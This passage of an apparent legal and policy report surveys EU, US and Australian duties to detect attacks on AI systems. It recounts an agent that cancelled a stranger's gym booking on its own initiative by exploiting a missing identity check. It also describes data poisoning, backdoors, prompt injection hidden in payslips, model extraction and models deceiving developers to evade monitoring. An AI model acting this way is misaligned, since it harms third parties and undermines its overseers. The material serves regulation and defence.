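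The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued the second notice on 11 August, about a much smaller incident that ABC News had reported the day before. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that a man named Andrew used OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Anthropic's Claude to book gym classes. The agent found that it could book months further ahead than the gym allowed. When Andrew, who was fourth on a waiting list, asked whether it could move him to the top, it replied that it had already cancelled the booking of the person in first place as a test.

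The booking software checked users' identities before letting them make a reservation or join a waiting list, but not before letting them cancel. The agent could therefore remove the stranger but not put them back. Security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had invited the result by asking for something no legitimate feature allowed, but the ABC reported that the first cancellation came before he asked.

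The notice classifies the incident as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with the user's intention. It advises individuals to restrict agents to low-risk tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions. Restricting the agent to low-risk tasks would not have helped here, because booking a gym class is already a low-risk task. The risk came from what the agent could access, and it fell on someone who had never agreed to use an agent. Requiring approval would have helped if the agent had to ask before cancelling anything.

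### Harm without an attacker

Nobody intended to attack the gym, so whether a duty to detect attacks covers the incident depends on who has the duty and how the text defines an attack.

One account cancelled another account's booking without permission, and the request would have looked the same if a malicious person had typed it. Ordinary security practice fairly clearly calls for the company that runs the booking software to block or at least notice such requests. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July, since it had to deal with an intrusion whatever the models' purpose was.

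A duty limited to attacks on machine-learning systems would not apply to the person or company running the agent, because nobody had tampered with the agent or its inputs. ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack requires specially crafted input, and there was none. But EN 304 223 also recommends analysing logs for "unexpected behaviour", which covers the cancellation. The May guidance covers it too, because its scope explicitly includes risks from an agent's own behaviour.

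The wider wording is more practical because an operator usually can't tell at first whether an attacker is involved. If the bank's assistant prepares a payment that the customer never requested, the cause may be a hidden instruction or a misread question, and the bank has to stop the payment either way. A duty to notice every unexpected action would produce too many alerts, since language models make many harmless mistakes. A better trigger would be an action that exceeds the user's permissions or affects someone else's account, and software can often check for both.

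Reporting rules may need a similar change. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing US definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The cause still matters once the payment has stopped, because a hidden instruction may also be in other customers' invoices, while a misread question probably affects only one customer.

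## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is one of the few general laws that explicitly mention detecting attacks on models. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to include measures to detect several kinds of attack "where appropriate". But in July 2026 the EU postponed this duty until December 2027 at the earliest, and the standard meant to provide the technical details is still a draft. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models have had a binding cybersecurity duty since August 2025, but its text doesn't mention detection.

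### Which systems are high-risk

Whether Article 15 applies to a system depends mainly on the system's purpose. According to the National Law Review's summary, the Act's list of high-risk stand-alone uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

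The bank's assistant probably falls outside both groups. Answering questions and preparing payments are not on the list, even though an attacker could use the assistant to steal money. The Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety or rights, so Article 15 may not apply to a system that attracts thieves. If the bank also lets the assistant assess whether customers can repay a loan, the assistant becomes high-risk. The examples below assume that the bank does this.

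Most of the duties fall on the provider, which puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. The Act uses "operator" for both, and for importers and distributors. The bank is both the provider and the deployer of its loan assistant, and the supplier provides only the model inside it.

### The wording of Article 15(5)

Under Article 15(5), high-risk systems must be "resilient" against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical solutions have to suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they "shall include, where appropriate," measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the following:

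| Named in Article 15(5) | Example for the loan assistant | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A contractor adds invented loan histories to the fine-tuning data | Many near-identical records from one source |
| Model poisoning | The supplier's model contained a backdoor before the bank fine-tuned it | Odd answers after a particular phrase |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An applicant's payslip contains text that makes the model overstate the income | The model's figure differs from the payslip's |
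| Confidentiality attacks | A competitor copies the model by querying it | Thousands of similar applications, none completed |
| Model flaws | The model favours long applications, and applicants find out | Approval rates that rise with length |

Because the verbs are joined by "and", a provider that filters inputs but never looks for attacks that got through has only covered "prevent". Readers can easily miss this in the European Commission's *Article 15*, an online edition of the text, because its introductory summary mentions only measures "to prevent cyber-attacks". The Commission notes that its summaries are not legally binding.

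"Where appropriate" is harder to interpret. It could mean that a provider chooses suitable methods but must have some way of detecting each attack. It could also mean that a provider may leave out detection where it would add little, for example if a clerk recalculates every applicant's income from the payslip. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees "some element of proportionality" in the clause. On either reading, a provider that leaves out detection would presumably have to explain why.

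Copying a model does not fit the opening requirement well, because it does not alter the model's outputs. But the list includes confidentiality attacks, and the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* counts model theft among them. The Act therefore covers the 100,000 queries more clearly than EN 304 223 does, if the system they target is high-risk.

The AI Act does not name prompt injection. An instruction hidden in a payslip is an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" if following an outsider's instruction counts as a mistake. A bank using the model would certainly think so, although the model did what the text told it to do.

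Article 15 sets requirements for the system, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting them. The compliance checklist *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, extends this responsibility to deployers. That seems too broad, because Article 26 lists deployers' obligations separately.

### Logs and who must read them

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and a provider can detect little without such records. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk and support later monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article does not mention attacks, and it specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the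 people who verified the result.

The bank would therefore have to decide for itself whether to log the full text of loan applications. Logging only times and account numbers would probably not be enough.

Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack* explains that Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. A bank that deleted its logs after 90 days to protect customers' privacy would need such a law to justify it. Deployers only have to keep logs under their control, so the bank doesn't have to keep records that its supplier never sends.

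Deployers must also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the content of this binding duty depends on what the provider wrote. If the provider tells staff to watch the approval rate and does not mention attacks, staff who watch only the approval rate have followed the instructions. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

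Under an exception for financial institutions, a bank fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law, and it keeps the logs with the documents required under that law. As a deployer, the bank would therefore look mainly to its financial supervisor to learn how closely it must watch the loan assistant. It must still suspend a dangerous system and report the problem.

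Article 72 contains the firmest duty to examine records. After a system goes on sale or into use, its provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on its performance to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. EN 304 223 only recommends that operators analyse their logs, but a provider that stored this data for years without analysing it would break the Act. The Act still leaves room for weak monitoring, because the effort has to be proportionate and the data concern performance in general. A provider could study accuracy every month and still miss a campaign to copy its model, because copying does not change accuracy.

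The supplier may hold much of the evidence. Article 25(4) requires the bank and the supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the bank needs to comply. The bank could use this requirement to obtain the supplier's logs and test results. In 2023, allied agencies advised suppliers to provide audit logs, but advice gives a customer little leverage when a large supplier refuses.

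### Reporting harm

Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as they establish that their system caused it, or probably did. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, providers must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, but within 10 days if someone died and within two days in the most widespread or severe cases.

The Act defines a serious incident by its result. *Chapter IX*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the text, lists four kinds: death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. An attack that causes none of these doesn't have to be reported.

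If someone poisons the loan assistant's training data so that it rejects applicants with foreign surnames, the bank would probably have to report the incident under Article 73 because it breaches laws against discrimination. If someone copies the model, no customer suffers and the bank has nothing to report. It also has nothing to report if it catches a doctored payslip before approving the loan, although a warning could help other banks.

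For high-risk uses such as credit assessment, Article 73(9) also narrows the duty for providers that already report under equivalent EU rules. Under the AI Act, they need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A bank might then report the discriminatory model under the AI Act and a large theft under financial law, even if the same attacker caused both.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These rules apply whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system, so they may cover the bank's supplier today.

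Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test the models, reduce those risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers must also "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. According to Recital 114, which explains the law's purpose but imposes no duties of its own, this requirement applies even when the model is embedded in another product.

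Unlike Article 15(5), Article 55 does not list attacks or use a verb such as "detect". A supplier that had no way of noticing theft could hardly claim adequate protection, but the Commission would have to infer from the word "adequate" that suppliers are expected to detect it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further than the Act, but signing it is voluntary. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to measures that include intrusion-detection tools on their networks and a team that monitors the alerts, though they may use other measures that achieve the same aim. They also commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's parameters, within five days of learning of it.

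These security measures are mainly meant to stop someone from breaking in and stealing the model file. They do much less against extraction, because an intrusion detector would classify the 100,000 queries as normal traffic from the bank. The Code also lists monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. That could catch some attempts to override a model's safeguards, but probably not extraction.

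Model providers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard is available. The Code has less legal force than such a standard. In recital 41 of its 2026 amendment to the Act, the EU states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not give a presumption of conformity.

### The postponement and the position in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's main reasons were delays in producing standards and guidance and in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 15.

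| Duty | Who must act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resist and detect attacks on high-risk systems (15) | Provider | Postponed |
| Build in logging and keep logs (12, 19) | Provider | Postponed |
| Agree in writing on information and access (25) | Provider and its suppliers | Postponed |
| Monitor the system and keep logs (26) | Deployer | Postponed |
| Analyse performance and report serious incidents (72, 73) | Provider | Formally applies, probably without effect yet |
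| Protect models with systemic risk (55) | Model provider | Applies since 2 August 2025 |

Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so they have applied since August 2026. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. Until those rules apply, a provider can reasonably argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor.

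The amendment also clarifies a grace period that may matter more than the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market or in service on the relevant date doesn't have to meet the rules until its design changes significantly. The grace period also covers new units of the same type and model. If the bank launches its loan assistant in November 2027, it could run the assistant for years without the detection measures in Article 15(5). The amendment leaves open whether monthly fine-tuning would count as a significant change. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

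By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does. It may then limit the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15, for products covered by those laws. For machinery, it will write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation.

### Penalties

Once Article 15 applies, a provider that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. For large companies the limit is the higher figure, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined at most €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies it is the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. The 2026 amendment extends this lower limit to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. It also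 adds fines for companies that break the rules on written agreements between providers and suppliers.

National authorities enforce most of these rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model that the system's provider, or another company in the same group, also developed. Exceptions include many systems provided by financial institutions. A supplier that sells its own chatbot would usually answer to the AI Office, while the bank would answer to a national authority. To compel a company to cooperate or comply, the AI Office can impose payments of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

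The Commission can also fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The providers' duties began in August 2025, but Article 101, which contains the power to fine, was excluded from the rules that took effect then, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. It has applied since August 2026.

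### The draft standard, prEN 18282

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it receive a presumption of conformity. An authority has to overcome that presumption to fine them, whereas a provider that chose its own methods has to show that they were good enough.

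The relevant text for Article 15(5) is *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard known as prEN 18282 from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's three official standards bodies. Work on the draft began in October 2024, according to the German standards body DIN. National bodies invited comments on it in 2026, and the comment period in Lithuania ran from 15 May to 14 July. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the standard on 12 January 2027, and the catalogue still lists it as "Not Harmonized".

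If that date holds, the Commission will have almost eleven months to cite the standard before the first high-risk duties apply. To avoid further delay, the drafting committee has set strict time limits for dealing with comments, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

The drafters follow the Act's wording closely. They take its five kinds of attack or weakness and write separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each one. They define detection as identifying actual or attempted attacks during training, deployment or operation, so it includes failed attacks.

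The draft also settles some doubts about the Act's vocabulary. It explicitly includes model extraction, model inversion and membership inference among confidentiality attacks. It defines "control", an odd verb in the Act, as a measure that limits the consequences of attacks over time. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection and adds a clause on threats to generative models.

The 25 clauses on the five attacks average about half a page each, which leaves little room for detailed methods. The drafters recognise that techniques are not equally mature for every kind of system. Where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", a provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible because many detectors perform badly against attackers who adapt, but it means assessors will have to judge explanations as well as measurements.

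The chapter on testing may be more useful than the detection clauses. One of its clauses covers what testers assume the attacker knows, which is needed to interpret a detection rate, and another covers the criteria for passing.

Providers of some products could avoid the standard. The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. If a high-risk AI system meets those requirements under the conditions in that law, authorities must treat it as complying with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The 2026 amendment repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. This option would suit a company that sells AI products better than a bank that builds a loan assistant for its own use, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products placed on the market.

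### Whether EN 304 223 counts

EN 304 223 has no special legal effect under the AI Act. It is a European standard, but the EU has not cited it in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard for the Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI. The draft prEN 18282 does not incorporate EN 304 223 by reference, because it lists no other document as necessary for applying the draft.

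Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider could still use EN 304 223 as evidence of compliance. Its rules on audit trails, testing and incident plans would help. But the provider would have to show separately how it looks for attacks, because it can conform to the standard without analysing logs.

### Whether the clause is too vague to enforce

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55. They find that the legal terms do not fully match research on machine learning. For instance, the Act requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle" but does not explain how much variation is acceptable or exactly when a lifecycle begins and ends.

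Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, while Article 15(5) requires them to be "resilient" to attackers. Read literally, the Act is oddly stricter about deliberate attacks, which are harder to withstand than errors and faults. The references to appropriate measures soften this requirement, but they introduce the uncertainty that critics object to.

An authority might discover that the bank has no detector for doctored payslips and propose a fine. The bank could reply that published detectors fail against determined attackers, so installing one would not have been appropriate. The authority could answer that the bank could at least have compared the model's income figures with those on the payslips, which costs little and needs no specialised detector. The authority has the better argument, but neither side could have been certain of the outcome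 beforehand. This uncertainty may cost careful companies more than careless ones, because careful companies will pay for measures that may never be required.

Regulators can enforce a vaguely worded law. The EU's data protection law has required "appropriate" security since 2018, and regulators have fined companies under it. A more exact clause would also become outdated. If legislators had written a threshold for image classifiers in 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, it would be of little use for a language model that reads payslips.

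Supporters of the Act's approach expect standards to supply the missing detail, and the Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. The postponement supports both sides. The EU delayed the duties partly because standards were late, which amounted to accepting that companies would struggle to apply the text alone, but also showed that it regards standards as the remedy.

The draft standard is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. Article 15 can be turned into checks, as the Fraunhofer institute has done with a yes-or-no question about whether an alert system detects unusual behaviour and warns people when performance drops. But a provider could answer yes and still miss every copying campaign. The final standard will need to specify what evidence would reveal each attack. If it does so but lets each provider set its own pass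 mark, the bank will know what to document but not how good its detector has to be.

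## Laws and defence contracts in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on protecting AI systems from attack, so a private company must follow NIST's guidance only when another rule or a promise requires it. Three states now require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Congress has ordered the Department of Defense to write AI security requirements into its contracts. Courts, customers and insurers can also use guidance to judge whether a company was careful. The state laws set deadlines for reporting disasters but contain little on how a developer would notice one. Defence contractors already have a firmer duty to look for attacks, but it covers computer systems in general, and the AI-specific requirements are unfinished.

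### Three state laws on one template

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as following the same core template.

The three laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The bank is outside all three laws because fine-tuning another company's model takes far less computing, but its supplier may well be covered.

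| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describe the approach to ten subjects | Describe it "in detail" | As in California, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovering it | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning such facts |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
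| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

### How a published framework becomes binding

The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Four of the ten subjects the framework must cover bear on security. The developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights (the parameters) from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and describe how it incorporates national and international standards.

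None of the states names a NIST document in that list or tells developers which standards to adopt. A standard becomes enforceable through the penalty clause, which covers a large developer that breaks its own framework. For example, the supplier might write in its framework that it applies NIST's control on automated, near-real-time analysis to everything its model produces. If it later switches the analysis off to save money, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, even though NIST never required the company to use the control.

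A company that writes only that it "takes account of recognised standards" promises almost nothing and risks very little, so the laws give companies a reason to be vague. New York counters this by requiring detail, and all three states prohibit materially false statements about compliance with a framework. The fines are modest. For a company with annual revenue above $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

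The frameworks also cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The supplier could comply while ignoring doctored invoices and the copying of the bank's assistant.

Voluntary guidance can become binding in a second way. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer may then declare that it will follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, and after that, failing to follow it violates state law. New York has the same option. Illinois law directs the state's emergency agency to designate such documents, but only if they also require independent audits, which narrows the choice considerably. NIST's taxonomy of attacks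 would not qualify in any of the three states, because it sets no standard for reporting incidents.

### Which incidents count

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the other two states use the same list:

- access to, tampering with or theft of model weights, without authorisation, that results in death or bodily injury
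- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The reporting rules in these laws exclude most thefts because they require an injury. If someone copies a supplier's weights and sells them to a competitor, the supplier has nothing to report unless somebody is hurt. An earlier version of New York's law listed unauthorised access to the weights as an incident without requiring an injury, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. California counts theft that damages property only in its whistleblower chapter, where the definition helps decide which employees the law protects.

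Extraction through queries fits the list even less well, since the attacker never accesses the weights. The EU's reporting duty has a similar gap because it also depends on the harm done.

The fourth kind of incident requires no injury, but it may be the hardest to discover because the model is concealing what it does. A developer that hardly monitors its models is unlikely to find one to report.

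### From reporting to detecting

Suppose a thief copies the supplier's weights on 1 March, and the supplier's network log records an unusually large transfer. On 20 March the thief uses the model to disable a hospital's computers, and patients are injured. On 2 April an analyst reads the log, and the police tell the supplier about the hospital. On 12 April managers formally conclude that a critical safety incident has occurred.

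In New York and Illinois, the supplier probably has until 5 April, because by 2 April it had learned enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, but its law does not define "discovering". The deadline is 17 April if the term means learning the facts and 27 April if it means concluding that an incident had occurred.

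New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or of forming a reasonable belief that it did. The original plan, described in the governor's signing memo, mentioned only the determination. The memo is reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The reasonable-belief trigger prevents a company from postponing the deadline by postponing its decision.

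If nobody reads the log and the police never notify the company, no deadline begins in any of the three states. "Learning" a fact ordinarily means that a person comes to know it, and an unread record does not easily fit that meaning. US courts sometimes treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge, so a company that ordered its staff not to look would be at greater risk than one that merely neglected to look.

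A better argument for a duty to detect rests on the framework. A large developer must describe how it identifies incidents and then do what it described, so having no method would break the law. However, the states set no minimum. "We investigate when customers, researchers or the police contact us" is arguably a method, so a developer that wrote this could comply without ever examining its own systems. Readers of the framework would at least see how little the developer did. New York's new enforcement office can make rules, and could use them to require more.

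Smaller frontier developers, such as a start-up with large investors and little revenue, have even less reason to look for incidents. They do not have to publish a framework. They must report incidents, but a company that never looks for them complies with this duty, and one that finds an incident and does not report it faces no fine under these laws, because the penalty applies only to large developers.

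### The Illinois audits

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

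If the supplier promises in its framework that staff review every alarm about access to the weights within a day, the auditor can ask for the alarm records and check whether they did. The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in another section, so the auditor need not check whether the supplier reported them on time.

The auditor also measures each company mainly against its own framework. A company that promises one annual review and carries it out will therefore have fewer deviations to explain than one that promises daily reviews and misses a tenth of them. Customers who compare audit reports will need to read the frameworks as well.

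### The defence authorisation act

Congress sets defence policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. Two sections of the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal with attacks on AI systems.

Section 1512 directs the Department of Defense to adopt its own AI security policy within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) lists model tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which someone hides harmful code in a saved model file so that it runs when a user loads the file. The EU's legislators, by contrast, covered prompt injection and model extraction only in general wording. The Department's policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring systems, but the section does not specify what to monitor or how often.

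Section 1513 calls for a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Department of Defense. The framework covers data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats, as well as "continuous monitoring, and incident reporting procedures" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The department must also evaluate commercial monitoring products. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems.

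As far as feasible, the framework is to draw on NIST's Special Publication 800 series, which includes the catalogue of controls. The department must then amend its procurement rules (DFARS), or take similar action, to require contractors to implement the framework. A NIST control that a company could have ignored then becomes a term of its contract. If the department copies only the controls' formal requirements, however, contractors will not have to follow NIST's AI-specific explanations of them.

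Congress also told the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the security benefits, so the final requirements may be less strict than the list of threats suggests.

### How far implementation has come

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework and requires only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. After that date, *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate, still described the framework as under development. The department's review under section 1512 was due by 31 August and goes to two congressional committees, but the law does not require anyone to publish it.

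The framework is also meant to extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme the department is now revising, which checks whether contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. Many contractors were to need an outside assessment from 10 November 2026. On 13 July the department suspended that requirement and began a 60-day review, while keeping self-assessments, according to Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. CMMC began with a provision in the act for 2020 and took years to finalise, which suggests contractors will wait some time for the AI version.

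Training has moved faster. In November, a senior official described plans to make AI a "fundamental requirement" in training the department's cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). Both sections of the act call for training, but training places no duty on a contractor.

The older contract terms remain in force, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) lists among them NIST SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements, and the duty to report cyber incidents. One of the 110 requirements is to monitor systems, including inbound and outbound traffic, to detect attacks and signs of attacks. Contractors must report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it. Together, these terms close the gap in the state laws, because a contractor that never looks for attacks has broken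 the monitoring requirement even if it never discovers an incident and the reporting deadline never begins. The terms would help against the theft of a model file from a contractor's server, but they are less well suited to an instruction hidden in a document, since the network traffic looks normal.

With outside assessments suspended, much depends on whether contractors assess themselves honestly. Robinson, Jefcoat and colleagues (2026), in *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DOD's Suspension of CMMC Phase 2*, warn that contractors still face claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. In March 2025, the contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a claim. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 against the NIST requirements, but a consultant later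 put the score at minus 142.

Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* says that many companies accepted earlier defence security clauses without investing enough to understand or meet them, and predicts the same with AI. A contractor could easily claim to monitor its model continuously when it only stores the logs.

The House Armed Services Committee has published a subcommittee proposal for the fiscal 2027 act that includes a departmental programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

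### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

A person who sues for negligence in the United States generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss through that failure. Guidance helps courts decide whether the defendant took reasonable care because it is evidence of what a careful organisation would have done.

The classic case on industry practice, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also concerns detection. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no reliable radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may fall short of reasonable care. By analogy, a bank could not defend itself merely by showing that other banks also did not read their logs.

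Legislators have also linked NIST's guidance to negligence. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if they reasonably follow a recognised security framework, including several of NIST's. That law is about stolen personal data, and extending the idea to attacks on models is still mainly an argument. Wallsten and Oh Lam predict that courts will treat a NIST standard on agents as the measure of care.

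Suppose a customer loses money to the doctored invoice and sues the bank for ignoring NIST's advice to track an AI system's actions. The bank could answer that the advice was voluntary and in draft. It would have a stronger answer on causation if following the advice would only have led someone to read the log the next morning, hours after the money had gone. The customer would do better to cite guidance that calls for approval before a harmful action, because following it would have stopped the payment. Many US courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the customer might have to rely on the contract with the bank or on banking law instead.

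The state laws still allow negligence suits but do not make them easier. SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. New York and Illinois do not let victims sue under their acts, but all three states preserve duties under other law. A victim suing for negligence could use the developer's published framework to show which precautions the developer considered necessary.

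The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February and separate from SB 315, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published both documents would therefore usually be protected even if it carelessly failed to notice an attack.

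### Customers and insurers

A private customer, such as a bank, can also write security guidance into a contract, as the Department of Defense does through its procurement rules. The bank would then have to prove only that the supplier broke its promise, not what reasonable care means. But the bank has far less bargaining power than the department, and a large supplier may offer only its standard terms.

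Insurance can have a similar effect, because an insurer may ask about security measures before it sells a policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack, arguing that its customer, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation.

That dispute was about logins, but an insurer could also ask whether the bank reviews its assistant's failed tool calls. If the bank falsely answered "yes", it could lose its cover.

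## How the guidance is used in practice

By December 2026, governments and standards bodies had taken up much of the guidance, but there was little evidence that organisations followed it. Australia requires its government agencies to monitor AI agents continuously, and national standards bodies have adopted EN 304 223. Yet in a British government survey, only about a quarter of the businesses that used or were considering AI had any security practices for AI. The clearest accounts of detected attacks come from large AI developers, which had commercial reasons to look for them.

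Evidence that an organisation cites a document, has a control in place or catches attacks does not establish the other two. The bank could cite EN 304 223 in its annual report without logging any tool calls. Its fraud team might stop the doctored invoice with a payment check older than any AI guidance, even if nobody on the team has read the standard.

### Australia's rule for its own agencies

The Digital Transformation Agency, an Australian government body, has extended its technical standard for AI in government to cover agents. Under criterion AGT.8.1, agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. This is firmer than the May 2026 joint guidance on agents, which only advises operators to monitor, even though an Australian agency helped write that guidance.

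The obligation is firm but general. Thirteen examples follow the criterion under the words "This may include", but only two mention attacks such as injection or poisoning, one concerning an agent's tools and the other its memory. The rest cover problems such as goal drift, conflicts between agents, slow responses and heavy processor use. Suppose an Australian agency runs an assistant that reads citizens' documents and prepares refunds. The agency could argue that it had met the criterion by constantly monitoring the assistant for errors and delays, even if it never looked for hidden instructions.

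As another example, the agency suggests evaluating the error messages from failed tool calls, mainly so that the system can fall back on another method. This might also expose an attacker, and David C at the NCSC recommended the same signal for noticing prompt injection.

Under a second criterion, AGT.8.2, agencies "should" set up a "control tower", a central system that shows which agents are running, what they cost and what risks they pose. Collecting and analysing data in real time is one of its optional functions. An agency therefore has to monitor continuously, but the standard does not specify how soon anyone must understand what the monitoring has recorded.

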